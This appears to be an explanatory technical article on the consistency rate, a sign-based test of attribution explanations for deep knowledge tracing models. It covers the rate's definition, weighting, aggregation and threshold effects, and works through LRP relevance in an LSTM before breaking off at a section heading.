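# Consistency between attribution signs and correctness as a test of explanation quality

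## What does the test check, and on what kind of model?

The consistency rate measures the quality of explanations for a neural network's predictions. It comes from research on educational software, where a network predicts from a student's earlier answers whether the student will get the next question right. An attribution method explains such a prediction by giving each earlier answer a signed score, positive if the answer raised the predicted chance of success and negative if it lowered it. The test assumes that a right answer should raise the predicted chance and a wrong answer should lower it, so the signs should match the student's marks. The consistency rate is the share of answers in a student's record whose signs match their marks.

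Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* as one check on a method for explaining networks of this kind. The test is easy to run because it needs only the attribution scores and the marks already in the data, but a high rate of consistency is harder to interpret.

### Knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing uses a student's earlier answers to predict how they will do on the next question. Tutoring software can use the prediction to skip or delay exercises that look too easy or too hard (Piech, Spencer and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Knowledge Tracing*). The record of earlier answers is a sequence of pairs $(q_i, a_i)$, where $q_i$ identifies a question or the skill it exercises and $a_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines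 the goal as predicting the conditional probability that the next answer is right, given the record so far and the identity of the next question.

Lu and colleagues give a short example for a mathematics student. The attributions in the last column come from their explanation method, not from the student's record.

| Question | Skill | Mark | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding numbers | right | 0.15 |
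| 2 | Adding numbers | right | 0.17 |
| 3 | Area of a rectangle | wrong | −0.05 |
| 4 | Area of a rectangle | right | 0.09 |
| 5 | Subtracting numbers | wrong | −0.20 |
| 6 | Subtracting numbers | right | 0.50 |
| 7 | Subtracting numbers | right | 0.58 |

The eighth question is again on subtraction, and the model puts the chance of a right answer at 0.746.

That model is an example of deep knowledge tracing (DKT), the name Piech and colleagues gave to knowledge tracing with a recurrent neural network. A recurrent network processes the record one answer at a time and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers called the hidden state. In the simplest version each step computes

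$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hx}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1} + b_h), \qquad y_t = \sigma(W_{yh}h_t + b_y)$$

where $x_t$ is the coded answer, $h_t$ the hidden state and $y_t$ the output. Training sets the weights $W$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can serve as a probability. Lu and colleagues use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a more elaborate design in which gates control how much of the old summary survives each step.

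The coding of $x_t$ matters for the test. For a dataset with $M$ different exercises, Piech and colleagues use a vector of $2M$ slots, all zero except one. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) puts the 1 in slot $k$ if the student answered a question on skill $k$ correctly and in slot $k+K$ if the answer was wrong, where $K$ is the number of skills. The data that Lu and colleagues used has 110 skills, which gives 220 slots. A right answer on subtraction and a wrong answer on subtraction are therefore two inputs with separate weights, rather than two values of one input.

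Piech and colleagues also tried coding the exercise and the mark separately, but got worse predictions. For datasets with very many exercises, they gave each combination of exercise and mark its own random vector. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) trained a DKT model that joins a learned vector for the skill to a learned vector for the mark. With all of these codings, the network receives the mark on every past answer.

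After each answer a student gives, the network outputs a probability of a correct answer for every type of exercise. Piech and colleagues show this for a student working through 50 exercises on the teaching site Khan Academy, beginning with two right answers on square roots and a wrong one on finding an x-intercept. Only the probability for the next question's type is used to predict the next answer, and training moves that probability towards the answer the student gave. Lu and colleagues call the output a probability of mastery, but nobody observes mastery directly, and the network learns only from answers.

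Bayesian knowledge tracing, an older approach, uses named quantities: the probabilities that a student has mastered a skill, will learn it, will guess right without it, or will slip despite it. The hidden state of a DKT model is a list of unlabeled numbers, 200 in the network of Piech and colleagues and 256 in that of Lu and colleagues. A teacher who wants to know why the network expects success on question eight therefore needs a further method.

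### What a signed attribution means

Attribution methods assign one number to each input. Padi and colleagues define these numbers for SHAP, a widely used method. A positive value means that the input raised the prediction relative to a reference, a negative value means that it lowered the prediction, and the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. Lu and colleagues use a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output value back through the network layer by layer. Its scores are called relevance.

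In the seven-question record, the two right answers on subtraction have by far the largest relevance, and the wrong answer on subtraction has the most negative. The two questions about rectangles have scores near zero, which Lu and colleagues find sensible because geometry has little to do with subtraction. But that judgment is about the size of the scores, and the consistency test checks only their signs. All seven signs match whether the answers were right or wrong, and they would still match if the relevance of the last answer were 0.01 instead of 0.58.

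A score of −0.20 on question five describes the wrong answer's effect on the network's output, not on the student's learning. The test also assumes that the sign does not depend on which outcome the network favours. If a network gives a student a 20 percent chance of success, a past wrong answer that helped lower that figure should still have a negative attribution, even though it supports the forecast of failure.

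### Two meanings of "correct"

Descriptions of the test use "correct" in two senses. Answer correctness is whether the student got a recorded question right, and it is part of the network's input. Prediction correctness is whether the network predicted the student's next answer correctly, which depends on an answer the network has not yet received.

In the original test, Lu and colleagues took sequences of 15 questions, gave the network the first 14 answers, and used the fifteenth to check its forecast. A probability above one half counted as a forecast of a right answer, and one below one half as a forecast of a wrong answer. They kept the sequences with correct forecasts, computed the relevance of each of the 14 answers, and compared its sign with whether the student had answered that question correctly. An answer is consistent if it is right and has positive relevance, or wrong and has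 negative relevance. The correctness of the forecast therefore affects only which sequences are included in the test.

If the learner in the seven-question record gets question eight right, the forecast of 0.746 was correct, because it was above one half; otherwise it was wrong. The input, the output, the seven relevance values and the agreement between signs and marks are the same either way. Under the selection rule of Lu and colleagues, though, the answer to question eight determines whether the record stays in the sample.

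A case in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) illustrates the same point with a student's ten answers on adding and subtracting fractions. For the prediction at the tenth step, most of the earlier answers raised the estimated chance of success, but not enough to change the forecast, which turned out to be wrong. A positive attribution means that an answer raised this estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will predict success.

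Some descriptions of the test blur the difference between a correct answer by the learner and a correct prediction by the model. Lu and colleagues introduce their experiment as a study of how the LRP results relate to "the model prediction results". *Interpreting Deep Knowledge Tracing Model on EdNet Dataset* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which repeats the test on records from a Korean tutoring service, uses nearly the same phrase. Both papers compare the signs with the learner's answers and use the predictions only to sort the sequences. On its own, though, the phrase implies that the test checks whether positive relevance goes with successful predictions. *Does Large Dataset Matter* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) avoids the ambiguity by describing a comparison between the sign of the relevance and the correctness of the answer.

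The papers also interpret a high rate differently. In 2020, it meant that most right answers contribute positively to the predicted probability and most wrong answers negatively, which is a claim about the network. In *Does Large Dataset Matter*, it means that LRP can properly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is a weaker claim, because the input already includes whether each answer was right or wrong.

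### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether agreement with the marks makes an explanation good depends on what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The distinction comes from work on language but remains standard more widely, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) draws it in much the same terms.

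If a knowledge-tracing network's output depends only on the student's most recent answer, a faithful explanation gives that answer all the credit and every earlier answer a score of zero, even if this looks odd to a teacher. An explanation that spread the credit over all the past answers on the same skill would misdescribe the network, but teachers would find it plausible because they would weigh the record that way themselves.

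Jacovi and Goldberg think the confusion is dangerous when someone relies on the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. They conclude that an evaluation of faithfulness should use neither human judgement of the explanations nor human-provided labels, since both bring in ideas about what the model *should* do. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a common practice that relies on human input, in which researchers score an explanation by how closely it matches the passages that human annotators highlighted.

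The consistency test relies on a student's marks, which are facts, rather than on annotators' opinions about an explanation. But it derives the expected signs from those marks by assuming that success makes later success more likely and failure makes it less likely. This assumption is a belief about learning and did not come from examining the network. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, the test therefore primarily measures plausibility. It is evidence about faithfulness only to the extent that the network follows the assumed rule. It is reasonable to guess that a network that predicts well does so, but the explanation is meant to reveal what rule the network follows.

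### Why there is no answer key

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that real situations offer no oracle to supply the true attributions. This rules out the obvious remedy of comparing an explanation's attributions with them.

A researcher who trains a DKT model can inspect every weight in it, but to say how much the wrong answer on question five contributed to the 0.746, they must also decide what the network would have received in its place. This could be a right answer to the same question, some average of possible answers, or a record with only six entries. These choices can give different results, and Padi and colleagues note that no single choice about the omitted inputs is the correct one. Removing an input from real data also usually means replacing it with an estimated value, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the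 Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) warns that the substitute may produce inputs unlike anything in the data.

Attribution methods make these choices differently, and their scores differ. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to one network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. SHAP gave the patient's body mass index a negative score, while integrated gradients gave it a positive one. Bai and colleagues ran LRP, SHAP and LIME on the same DKT model and the same students. LRP scores tended to change smoothly from one question to the next, LIME spread the credit more evenly, and SHAP concentrated it on the current question. Bai and colleagues left open which of the three was "closest to reality".

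"Reality" is ambiguous here. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* distinguishes the features responsible for the true outcome from the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. In knowledge tracing, the true outcome depends on what the student knows, while the prediction depends on whatever regularities the network picked up in training. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, argues that true explanations are ill-defined for real data because a network may rely on shortcuts that no person would expect. It therefore uses an artificial dataset of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds. Only the shape predicts the class, so it is reasonable to assume that a well-trained network relies on the shape, but real student records don't allow a similar assumption.

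Researchers therefore use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so results vary with the task and the model. Some measures score an explanation against a substitute answer key, for instance by counting how many of the most important inputs have the same sign in both. Rawal and colleagues object to keys that are fixed for each input, because these stay the same when the model changes. The consistency test uses such a key. For the seven-question record, the key is plus, plus, minus, plus, minus, plus, plus, whichever network made the prediction.

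## How is the consistency rate computed and aggregated?

Lu and colleagues define the consistency rate in words, as the percentage of answers in a sequence whose relevance has the expected sign. To write it as a formula, let $a_t$ be the mark on answer $t$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $R_t$ its relevance. The expression $2a_t - 1$ converts the mark into the expected sign: it equals $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. An answer is consistent when $(2a_t - 1)R_t$ is positive, and the rate for a sequence of $n$ answers is

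$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[(2a_t - 1)R_t > 0\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For the seven-question record, the calculation is as follows.

| Question | $a$ | $2a-1$ | $R$ | $(2a-1)R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
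| 5 | 0 | −1 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | +1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

All seven products are positive, so the rate is 7 out of 7, or 100%.

The formula needs a single relevance score for each answer. If the network codes an answer as a long row of zeros with a single 1, only the slot with the 1 receives relevance, and that is the answer's score. If the network codes each answer as a learned vector, every component of the vector gets its own score. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient and Generic Method for Interpreting Deep Learning based Knowledge Tracing*, compute these scores with Gradient*Input, which multiplies each component by the rate at which the output changes with it, and then add them together. The scores can have opposite signs, so an answer whose components score 0.30 and −0.28 totals 0.02 and counts as positive.

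The relevance must also refer to the chance of a right answer, even when the network predicts a wrong one. Some attribution software explains the predicted outcome instead. *TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that answer yes-or-no questions about sound recordings, defines a positive attribution as one that supports the answer the model gave. Under that convention, all the signs would flip for a student predicted to answer wrongly, and a fully consistent record would score 0%.

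### Large and small scores count the same

The rate counts every sign equally, regardless of the size of the relevance. If the explanation had given question 3 a relevance of 0.05 instead of −0.05, one sign in seven would be wrong and the rate would fall to 86%. It would fall by the same amount if question 7 had a relevance of −0.58 instead of 0.58, even though question 7 accounts for a third of the total relevance in the record, ignoring signs, and question 3 for only 3%.

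A weighted rate takes this into account. It divides the relevance on consistent answers by the total relevance, again ignoring signs:

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_t |R_t|\,\mathbf{1}\big[(2a_t-1)R_t>0\big]}{\sum_t |R_t|}$$

The sizes in the record add up to 1.74, which gives these results:

| Sign flipped | Consistency rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7/7 = 100% | 1.74/1.74 = 100% |
| Question 3 (size 0.05) | 6/7 = 86% | 1.69/1.74 = 97% |
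| Question 7 (size 0.58) | 6/7 = 86% | 1.16/1.74 = 67% |

Researchers who evaluate explanations of image models already weight attributions by size. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses artificial scenes and questions such as what material a small cyan sphere is made of. Its "relevance mass accuracy" is the total relevance on the pixels of the object the question is about, divided by the total relevance in the image. The measure first makes the relevance at each pixel non-negative, so it doesn't test signs.

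*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) proposes a measure that does use signs, Dual-Polarity Precision, for images in which experts have outlined the important region. It measures the fraction of positive attributions that fall inside the outline and the fraction of negative ones that fall outside. The equivalent for a student's record would be the share of positive relevance that falls on right answers and the share of negative relevance that falls on wrong ones. If question 7 has the flipped sign, all the positive relevance is still on right answers, but only 0.25 of the 0.83 units of negative relevance, or 30%, is on wrong answers. The two shares show that the fault is among the negative scores, which a single rate can't show.

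A drawback of weighting is that a few large scores can decide the result. Questions 6 and 7 hold 1.08 of the 1.74 units of relevance. If their signs were right and the other five were all wrong, the weighted rate would still be 62%, while the unweighted rate would be 29%. The weighted rate also depends on the sizes of the scores being accurate, not just their signs. In their study of the Korean tutoring data, Wang and colleagues check the signs with the consistency rate, then check the sizes by deleting answers in order of relevance.

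Sizes are also harder to compare between attribution methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. 24 thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable, and 19 said that they look at the signs of the most important inputs and regard a mismatch as a disagreement. The weighted rate divides by the total, which removes differences of scale but not differences in how methods spread their scores. If one method puts nearly all the relevance on the latest answer, its weighted rate depends almost entirely on that answer's sign. Both rates use the same scores, so a researcher can report both without computing new ones. A large gap between the rates means that the errors are mostly among the large scores or mostly among the small ones.

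### Scores at or near zero

A relevance of exactly zero is neither positive nor negative, so the definition counts the answer as inconsistent whether it was right or wrong. Other rules are possible, and they can give very different rates. Suppose the two questions about rectangles, one wrong and one right, had scores of zero:

| Treatment of zeros | Rate |
|---|---|
| Count as inconsistent | 5/7 = 71% |
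| Count as half consistent | 6/7 = 86% |
| Treat zero as positive | 6/7 = 86% |
| Leave out | 5/5 = 100% |

Treating zero as positive favours right answers over wrong ones, and a programmer can accidentally introduce this rule by writing "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". The choice between the other rules depends on what a zero means. If the network really doesn't use rectangles when it predicts subtraction, zero is the accurate score, and counting it as inconsistent penalizes an accurate explanation. Leaving zeros out avoids this, but a sequence with thirteen zeros and one matching sign would then score 100%, so the rate needs to come with the number of answers left out.

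*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) deals with a similar problem in explanations based on 32,768 internal features of a language model. It computes correlations between scores only over features with non-zero scores, because correlations over the full set would reflect agreement about which features to exclude rather than about the importance of the others. Including zeros would overstate the agreement there, whereas zeros lower the consistency rate under its strict definition.

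Scores close to zero are a more common problem than exact zeros. Wang and colleagues (2023) sorted past answers by whether they were recent and whether they tested the same skill as the question to be predicted. For one network, the average size of the relevance was about 0.036 for recent answers on the same skill and about 0.005 for distant answers on other skills. Removing the distant answers on other skills from the input left the accuracy of all five tested networks about the same. But these answers made up 27% of the records in one dataset and 37% in another, and they would make up the same share of the count in a consistency rate for the full sequences.

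The sign of a very small score can also be unstable. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a decision tree that predicts whether a patient has diabetes in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*. They kept the tree's structure fixed and calculated how much each score could change if two more cases with unknown outcomes joined the training data. One patient's blood pressure had a score of 0.001, and its size could range from 0.000 to 0.001. The same patient's glucose level had a score of 0.357, with a range from 0.334 to 0.365. The sign of the glucose score is secure, but the blood pressure score is barely distinguishable from no effect. Small scores are not always so uncertain. Another patient's blood pressure score was 0.003, and its size stayed between 0.002 and 0.004.

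These ranges rely on the structure of decision trees, so they can't be computed for a recurrent network. A researcher could instead train the network several times and see which signs stay the same. But a sign that changes between training runs isn't necessarily an error in the explanation, because the networks may use that answer differently.

A simpler remedy is to count only scores above a minimum size, or only a fixed number of the largest scores. *The Disagreement Problem* uses a fixed number when it compares two explanations. Its measure of sign agreement is the share of the $k$ most important inputs that appear in both explanations' lists with the same sign. For the consistency rate, the student's marks would take the place of one explanation. With $k = 3$, the seven-question record would be judged on questions 5, 6 and 7, so a wrong sign on question 3 would have no effect, while one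 on question 7 would lower the rate to 2 out of 3. The drawback is that someone has to choose $k$ or the minimum size, and should do so before seeing which choice gives the best rate.

### Combining the rates of many sequences

Lu and colleagues computed a consistency rate for each of 34,311 sequences in their 2020 test. They summarized the rates in a histogram with ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and highlighted the share of sequences with a rate of 90% or above.

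A histogram shows how the rates are distributed, but its shape depends partly on the bins. A sequence with 14 inputs has only 15 possible rates, from 0/14 to 14/14. The top bin contains two of them, 13/14 and 14/14, while the bin below it contains only 12/14. This makes the top bar taller relative to its neighbour than it would be if each bin covered the same number of possible rates.

The share of sequences at 90% or above discards most of the information in the histogram, and it can rank two datasets in the opposite order from the average rate. If every sequence in one dataset has 12 consistent answers out of 14, the average rate is 86% and no sequence reaches the threshold. If half the sequences in another dataset have 14 consistent answers and half have 7, the average rate is 75%, but 50% of the sequences reach the threshold.

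A researcher can average the consistency rates of the sequences, which gives each sequence equal weight, or pool all the answers and compute one rate, which gives each answer equal weight. For example, suppose one sequence has 10 answers, all consistent, and another has 190, of which 152 (80%) are consistent. The mean of the two rates is 90%, but the pooled rate is 162 out of 200, or 81%.

If all sequences have the same length, as in the tests of Lu and colleagues with 14 inputs each, the mean and the pooled rate are identical. But students with longer records still carry more weight, because cutting records into pieces of 15 answers yields ten sequences from a student with 150 answers and one from a student with 15. Average record length also differs a lot between datasets. The figures in Lu and colleagues' *Does Large Dataset Matter* work out at about 104 answers per learner for the American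 dataset, ASSISTments, and 211 for the Korean one, EdNet. Giving each student equal weight would require averaging the rates within each student's record and then averaging over students.

Another choice is whether to combine the positive and negative prediction groups, which contain the sequences with a predicted chance of a correct answer above and below one half, respectively. In the 2020 test on ASSISTments, 73% of the correctly predicted sequences were in the positive group. On EdNet, Wang and colleagues had 732,936 correctly predicted sequences in the positive group (92%) and 64,033 in the negative group. A combined rate for EdNet therefore reflects little of the negative group's result, since a fall of ten percentage points in that group's rate would lower the combined rate by less than one point.

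This difference in proportions can also distort comparisons between datasets. If 80% of the positive group and 50% of the negative group passed the threshold in both datasets, the combined share would be 72% for ASSISTments and 78% for EdNet, even though the explanations for each group did equally well in both datasets. Reporting the groups separately avoids this problem.

### The 90% threshold depends on length

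With 14 inputs, 90% is 12.6 answers, so a sequence needs at least 13 consistent answers to pass. This raises the effective threshold to 92.9% and allows only one inconsistent answer. With 199 inputs, a sequence needs at least 180 consistent answers, or 90.5%, and can have up to 19 inconsistent ones.

Chance also has a larger effect on short sequences. Suppose that every answer has the same probability of being consistent, 0.88, and that each is independent of the others. The probability that a sequence with 14 inputs passes is then the probability of 14 consistent answers plus the probability of exactly 13:

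$$0.88^{14} + 14 \times 0.88^{13} \times 0.12 \approx 0.167 + 0.319 = 0.486$$

About 49% of such sequences pass. For 199 inputs, the same calculation adds up the probabilities of 180 to 199 consistent answers and gives about 17%. The table shows results for the sequence lengths used in *Does Large Dataset Matter* (15, 50, 100 and 200), with the last answer of each sequence held back for the prediction. The final column repeats the calculation with a probability of 0.92.

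| Inputs | Consistent answers needed | Lowest passing rate | Share passing at 0.88 | Share passing at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 | 92.9% | 49% | 69% |
| 49 | 45 | 91.8% | 28% | 65% |
| 99 | 90 | 90.9% | 24% | 73% |
| 199 | 180 | 90.5% | 17% | 83% |

Within each column, the signs are equally good at every length, with an expected average rate of 88% or 92%. The share that passes changes with length because the rates of long sequences stay closer to the average. When the average is below the threshold, many short sequences pass by chance but few long ones do. Most long sequences pass when the average is above the threshold, and short ones fail more often by chance. The small dip at 49 inputs in the last column occurs because the required number of answers must be a whole number.

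These results depend heavily on the assumption that the signs are independent. The answers in a sequence come from the same student and the attributions explain the same prediction, so their signs are likely to be right or wrong together to some extent. Suppose the probability that a sign is right is 0.96 for half of the sequences and 0.80 for the other half. The average is still 0.88, but about 55% of sequences pass with 14 inputs and 50% with 199. This decline is much smaller than the one from 49% to 17% under independence, because half of the long sequences now almost always pass and the other half almost always fail.

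A comparison of threshold shares between lengths therefore can't show on its own whether the signs have become less accurate. In *Does Large Dataset Matter*, the tallest bar of the histogram is the 90–100% bin for sequences of 15 and 50 answers and the 80–90% bin for sequences of 100 and 200. Lu and colleagues take this as an indication that long sequences might affect the signs. With a constant probability of 0.88, the tallest bar would also shift from the higher bin to the lower one, but it would do so by 50 answers. The mean rate at each length would be a better test, since it would not change with length if the probability were constant.

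## Where does the sign of a relevance score come from?

A linear model multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products, so the sign of an input's contribution is the sign of $w_ix_i$. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes how LRP generalizes this reasoning to networks with many layers. In an LSTM, the sign of the relevance of a student's answer depends on the chain of weights between that answer and the output. It also depends on the value LRP starts from, which the papers on knowledge tracing leave unclear.

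### Passing relevance back through an LSTM

Besides the hidden state $h_t$, an LSTM keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state $C_t$, which can carry information across many steps. Lu and colleagues write the main steps as

$$\tilde C_t = \tanh(W_{ch}h_{t-1} + W_{cx}x_t + b_c)$$

$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde C_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t), \qquad y_t = \sigma(W_{yh}h_t + b_y)$$

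where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The candidate $\tilde C_t$ is the new material that could enter the cell state after answer $t$. Three gates, each between 0 and 1, control the flow: the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters, the forget gate $f_t$ how much of the old cell state remains, and the output gate $o_t$ how much reaches the hidden state. The weighted sum inside the last $\sigma$ is the logit, $z$. A logit of zero gives a probability of one half, and a negative logit gives a lower one.

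This example uses a network with a single hidden unit and a student who gets one subtraction question wrong and the next one right. The entry of $W_{cx}$ is −0.5 for a wrong answer on subtraction and 1.0 for a right one. To keep the arithmetic short, the gates are fixed at $i = 0.5$, $f = 0.8$ and $o = 0.9$, the output weight is 4, and the recurrent weight $W_{ch}$ and all biases are zero.

| | Wrong answer (step 1) | Right answer (step 2) |
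|---|---|---|
| Candidate | tanh(−0.5) = −0.462 | tanh(1.0) = 0.762 |
| Cell state | 0.5 × (−0.462) = −0.231 | 0.8 × (−0.231) + 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.196 |
| Hidden state | 0.9 × tanh(−0.231) = −0.204 | 0.9 × tanh(0.196) = 0.174 |

The logit after the second answer is 0.697, and the probability of a right answer to the third question is 0.67.

LRP goes through the same steps in reverse. It assigns a starting relevance to the output for the next question's skill and ignores the other outputs. For now, let this starting relevance be the logit, 0.697.

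At a weighted connection, neuron $j$ computes a sum $v_j = \sum_i w_{ij}v_i + b_j$ from the neurons below it. Each lower neuron receives a share of the relevance of $j$ in proportion to what it added to the sum:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}v_i + \frac{\delta}{N}\big(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v_j) + b_j\big)}{v_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v_j)}\,R_j$$

The small positive constant $\varepsilon$, the stabiliser, keeps the denominator away from zero. $N$ is the number of lower neurons, and $\delta$ is a switch. With $\delta = 1$, the lower neurons split the share of the bias and the stabiliser equally, and with $\delta = 0$, they receive none of it. Lu and colleagues choose $\delta = 0$ "to conserve more relevance for the lower-level neurons", although in their formula only $\delta = 1$ makes the shares add up to $R_j$.

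In the example, the hidden unit supplies the entire logit, so it receives all 0.697 of the relevance. The next step back is the multiplication by the output gate, where Lu and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal being gated and none to the gate. The tanh function doesn't change the relevance, so 0.697 passes to the cell state.

The cell state is a sum of the old memory and the new material, and the proportional rule applies again:

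$$R_{\text{old}} = \frac{-0.185}{0.196}\times 0.697 = -0.66, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.381}{0.196}\times 0.697 = 1.35$$

The forget and input gates receive nothing. In the last step, the answer takes its share of the candidate's relevance:

$$R_{x_t} = \frac{W_{cx}x_t}{W_{ch}h_{t-1} + W_{cx}x_t + b_c + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\cdot)}\,R_{\tilde C_t}$$

The dot stands for the rest of the denominator. Since the recurrent weight and the bias are zero here, each answer receives the full amount. The wrong answer gets a relevance of −0.66 and the right answer gets 1.35, which add up to the logit. In a larger network, LRP makes this calculation for every hidden unit and adds the results.

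### Which weights decide the sign

Most of the factors in this calculation are positive and can't affect the sign. Let $w_k$ be the output weight of hidden unit $k$ and $u_{k,t}$ the entry of $W_{cx}x_t$ for that unit, which is the contribution of answer $t$ to the candidate. Let $m_{k,t}$ be the complete sum inside the candidate's tanh, and let $T$ be the last step. If relevance starts from the logit, $\delta$ is zero and the stabiliser is negligible, the relevance that reaches answer $t$ directly through the cell state is

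$$R_t^{\text{direct}} = \sum_k w_k\,u_{k,t}\,g_{k,t}$$

$$g_{k,t} = o_{k,T}\,\frac{\tanh C_{k,T}}{C_{k,T}}\left(\prod_{r=t+1}^{T} f_{k,r}\right) i_{k,t}\,\frac{\tanh m_{k,t}}{m_{k,t}}$$

The gates are positive. The two fractions are also positive, because a number and its tanh have the same sign. Each hidden unit's direct path therefore has the sign of $w_k u_{k,t}$. In the example, this product is 4 × (−0.5) for the wrong answer and 4 × 1.0 for the right one.

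*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result for a simplified LSTM. It splits the relevance of each step into a product of forget gates, the gated signal at that step, which can have either sign, and a factor that is the same for all steps. The product of forget gates explains why old answers often have scores near zero. For example, forget gates of 0.8 multiply the score of the first of 14 answers by $0.8^{13}$, or about 0.05. They don't change the score's sign, which still counts fully in the consistency rate.

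With the one-slot coding of DKT, $u_{k,t}$ is a single learned weight for a combination of skill and mark. The network's design does not force the weights for right and wrong answers on the same skill to have opposite effects. Training creates this difference if students who answered correctly before tend to do so again.

The output weights depend on the skill of the next question, so the same answer can count in favour of success on one skill and against it on another. The network of Lu and colleagues has 220 kinds of answer and 110 outputs, which make 24,200 combinations. If the positive factors were equal for all hidden units, the sign for each combination would be the sign of an entry in the matrix product $W_{yh}W_{cx}$. A researcher could then compute the signs from the weights without any student's record.

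In a real network the factors differ between units, and the units' contributions can have opposite signs. Suppose two units contribute 0.6 and −0.5 to the relevance of a right answer, for a total of 0.1. If the first unit's output gate is half as open in another record, with all else equal, the contributions are 0.3 and −0.5, and a right answer has a relevance of −0.2. When most units' contributions have the same sign, such changes in the gates affect the size of the score but not its sign.

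The stabiliser has the same sign as the sum to which LRP adds it, so it shrinks each path's contribution but can't reverse its sign. A stabiliser of 0.001, which Arras and colleagues use for a network that classifies film reviews, lowers the right answer's relevance in the example from 1.35 to 1.34. A large stabiliser, though, shrinks some contributions more than others and can change the sign of a total that is close to zero.

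The treatment of biases matters more. If the output bias were −1.5 and $\delta$ were 1, the hidden unit would also receive the bias, and its relevance would be 0.697 − 1.5 = −0.80. Both answers would then get the opposite sign. In a network with 200 hidden units, each would receive only 1/200 of the bias, which could reverse the sign of a small contribution but not a large one. The sign rule above holds for the setting that Lu and colleagues chose.

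### Paths through earlier hidden states

The direct path carries only part of an answer's relevance. When the recurrent weights aren't zero, the candidate at each step also depends on the previous hidden state, which receives a share of the relevance and passes it back to earlier answers. Lu and colleagues say only that the calculation for earlier steps "might be slightly different". *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) specifies that an earlier cell state receives relevance both from the later cell state and through its own hidden state.

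Passing through a hidden state multiplies the path by a recurrent weight, which can be negative. If an answer enters through unit $j$ and then passes to unit $k$, the path has the sign of $w_k$ times the recurrent weight from $j$ to $k$ times $u_{j,t}$. In a network with one hidden unit, relevance can go back by either route at each step, so there are $2^{13}$, or 8,192, paths to the first of 14 answers, and a network with hundreds of units has far more.

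In the two-answer example, these paths can interfere with the direct one. The logit changes with the recurrent weight because the wrong answer now also affects the next candidate.

| Recurrent weight | Logit | Wrong answer, direct path | Wrong answer, through the hidden state | Wrong answer, total | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.66 | 0 | −0.66 | 1.35 |
| −1 | 0.82 | −0.65 | 0.25 | −0.40 | 1.23 |
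| −4 | 1.01 | −0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

With a recurrent weight of −4, the wrong answer has positive relevance. But deleting it from the record, with the gates still fixed, would raise the logit from 1.01 to 1.31, so it lowered the prediction overall. The discrepancy comes from the tanh function, which flattens for large inputs. The earlier hidden state contributes 0.82 of the 1.82 inside the tanh and therefore gets 45% of the candidate's relevance. Without that state, the candidate would fall only from 0.95 to 0.76, or by a fifth. The proportional rule therefore assigns too much relevance to the indirect path, enough to change the sign.

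The example shows that LRP can produce a wrong sign even when its rules are applied exactly. But a recurrent weight of −4 is extreme, and the example doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

### Why the gates receive nothing

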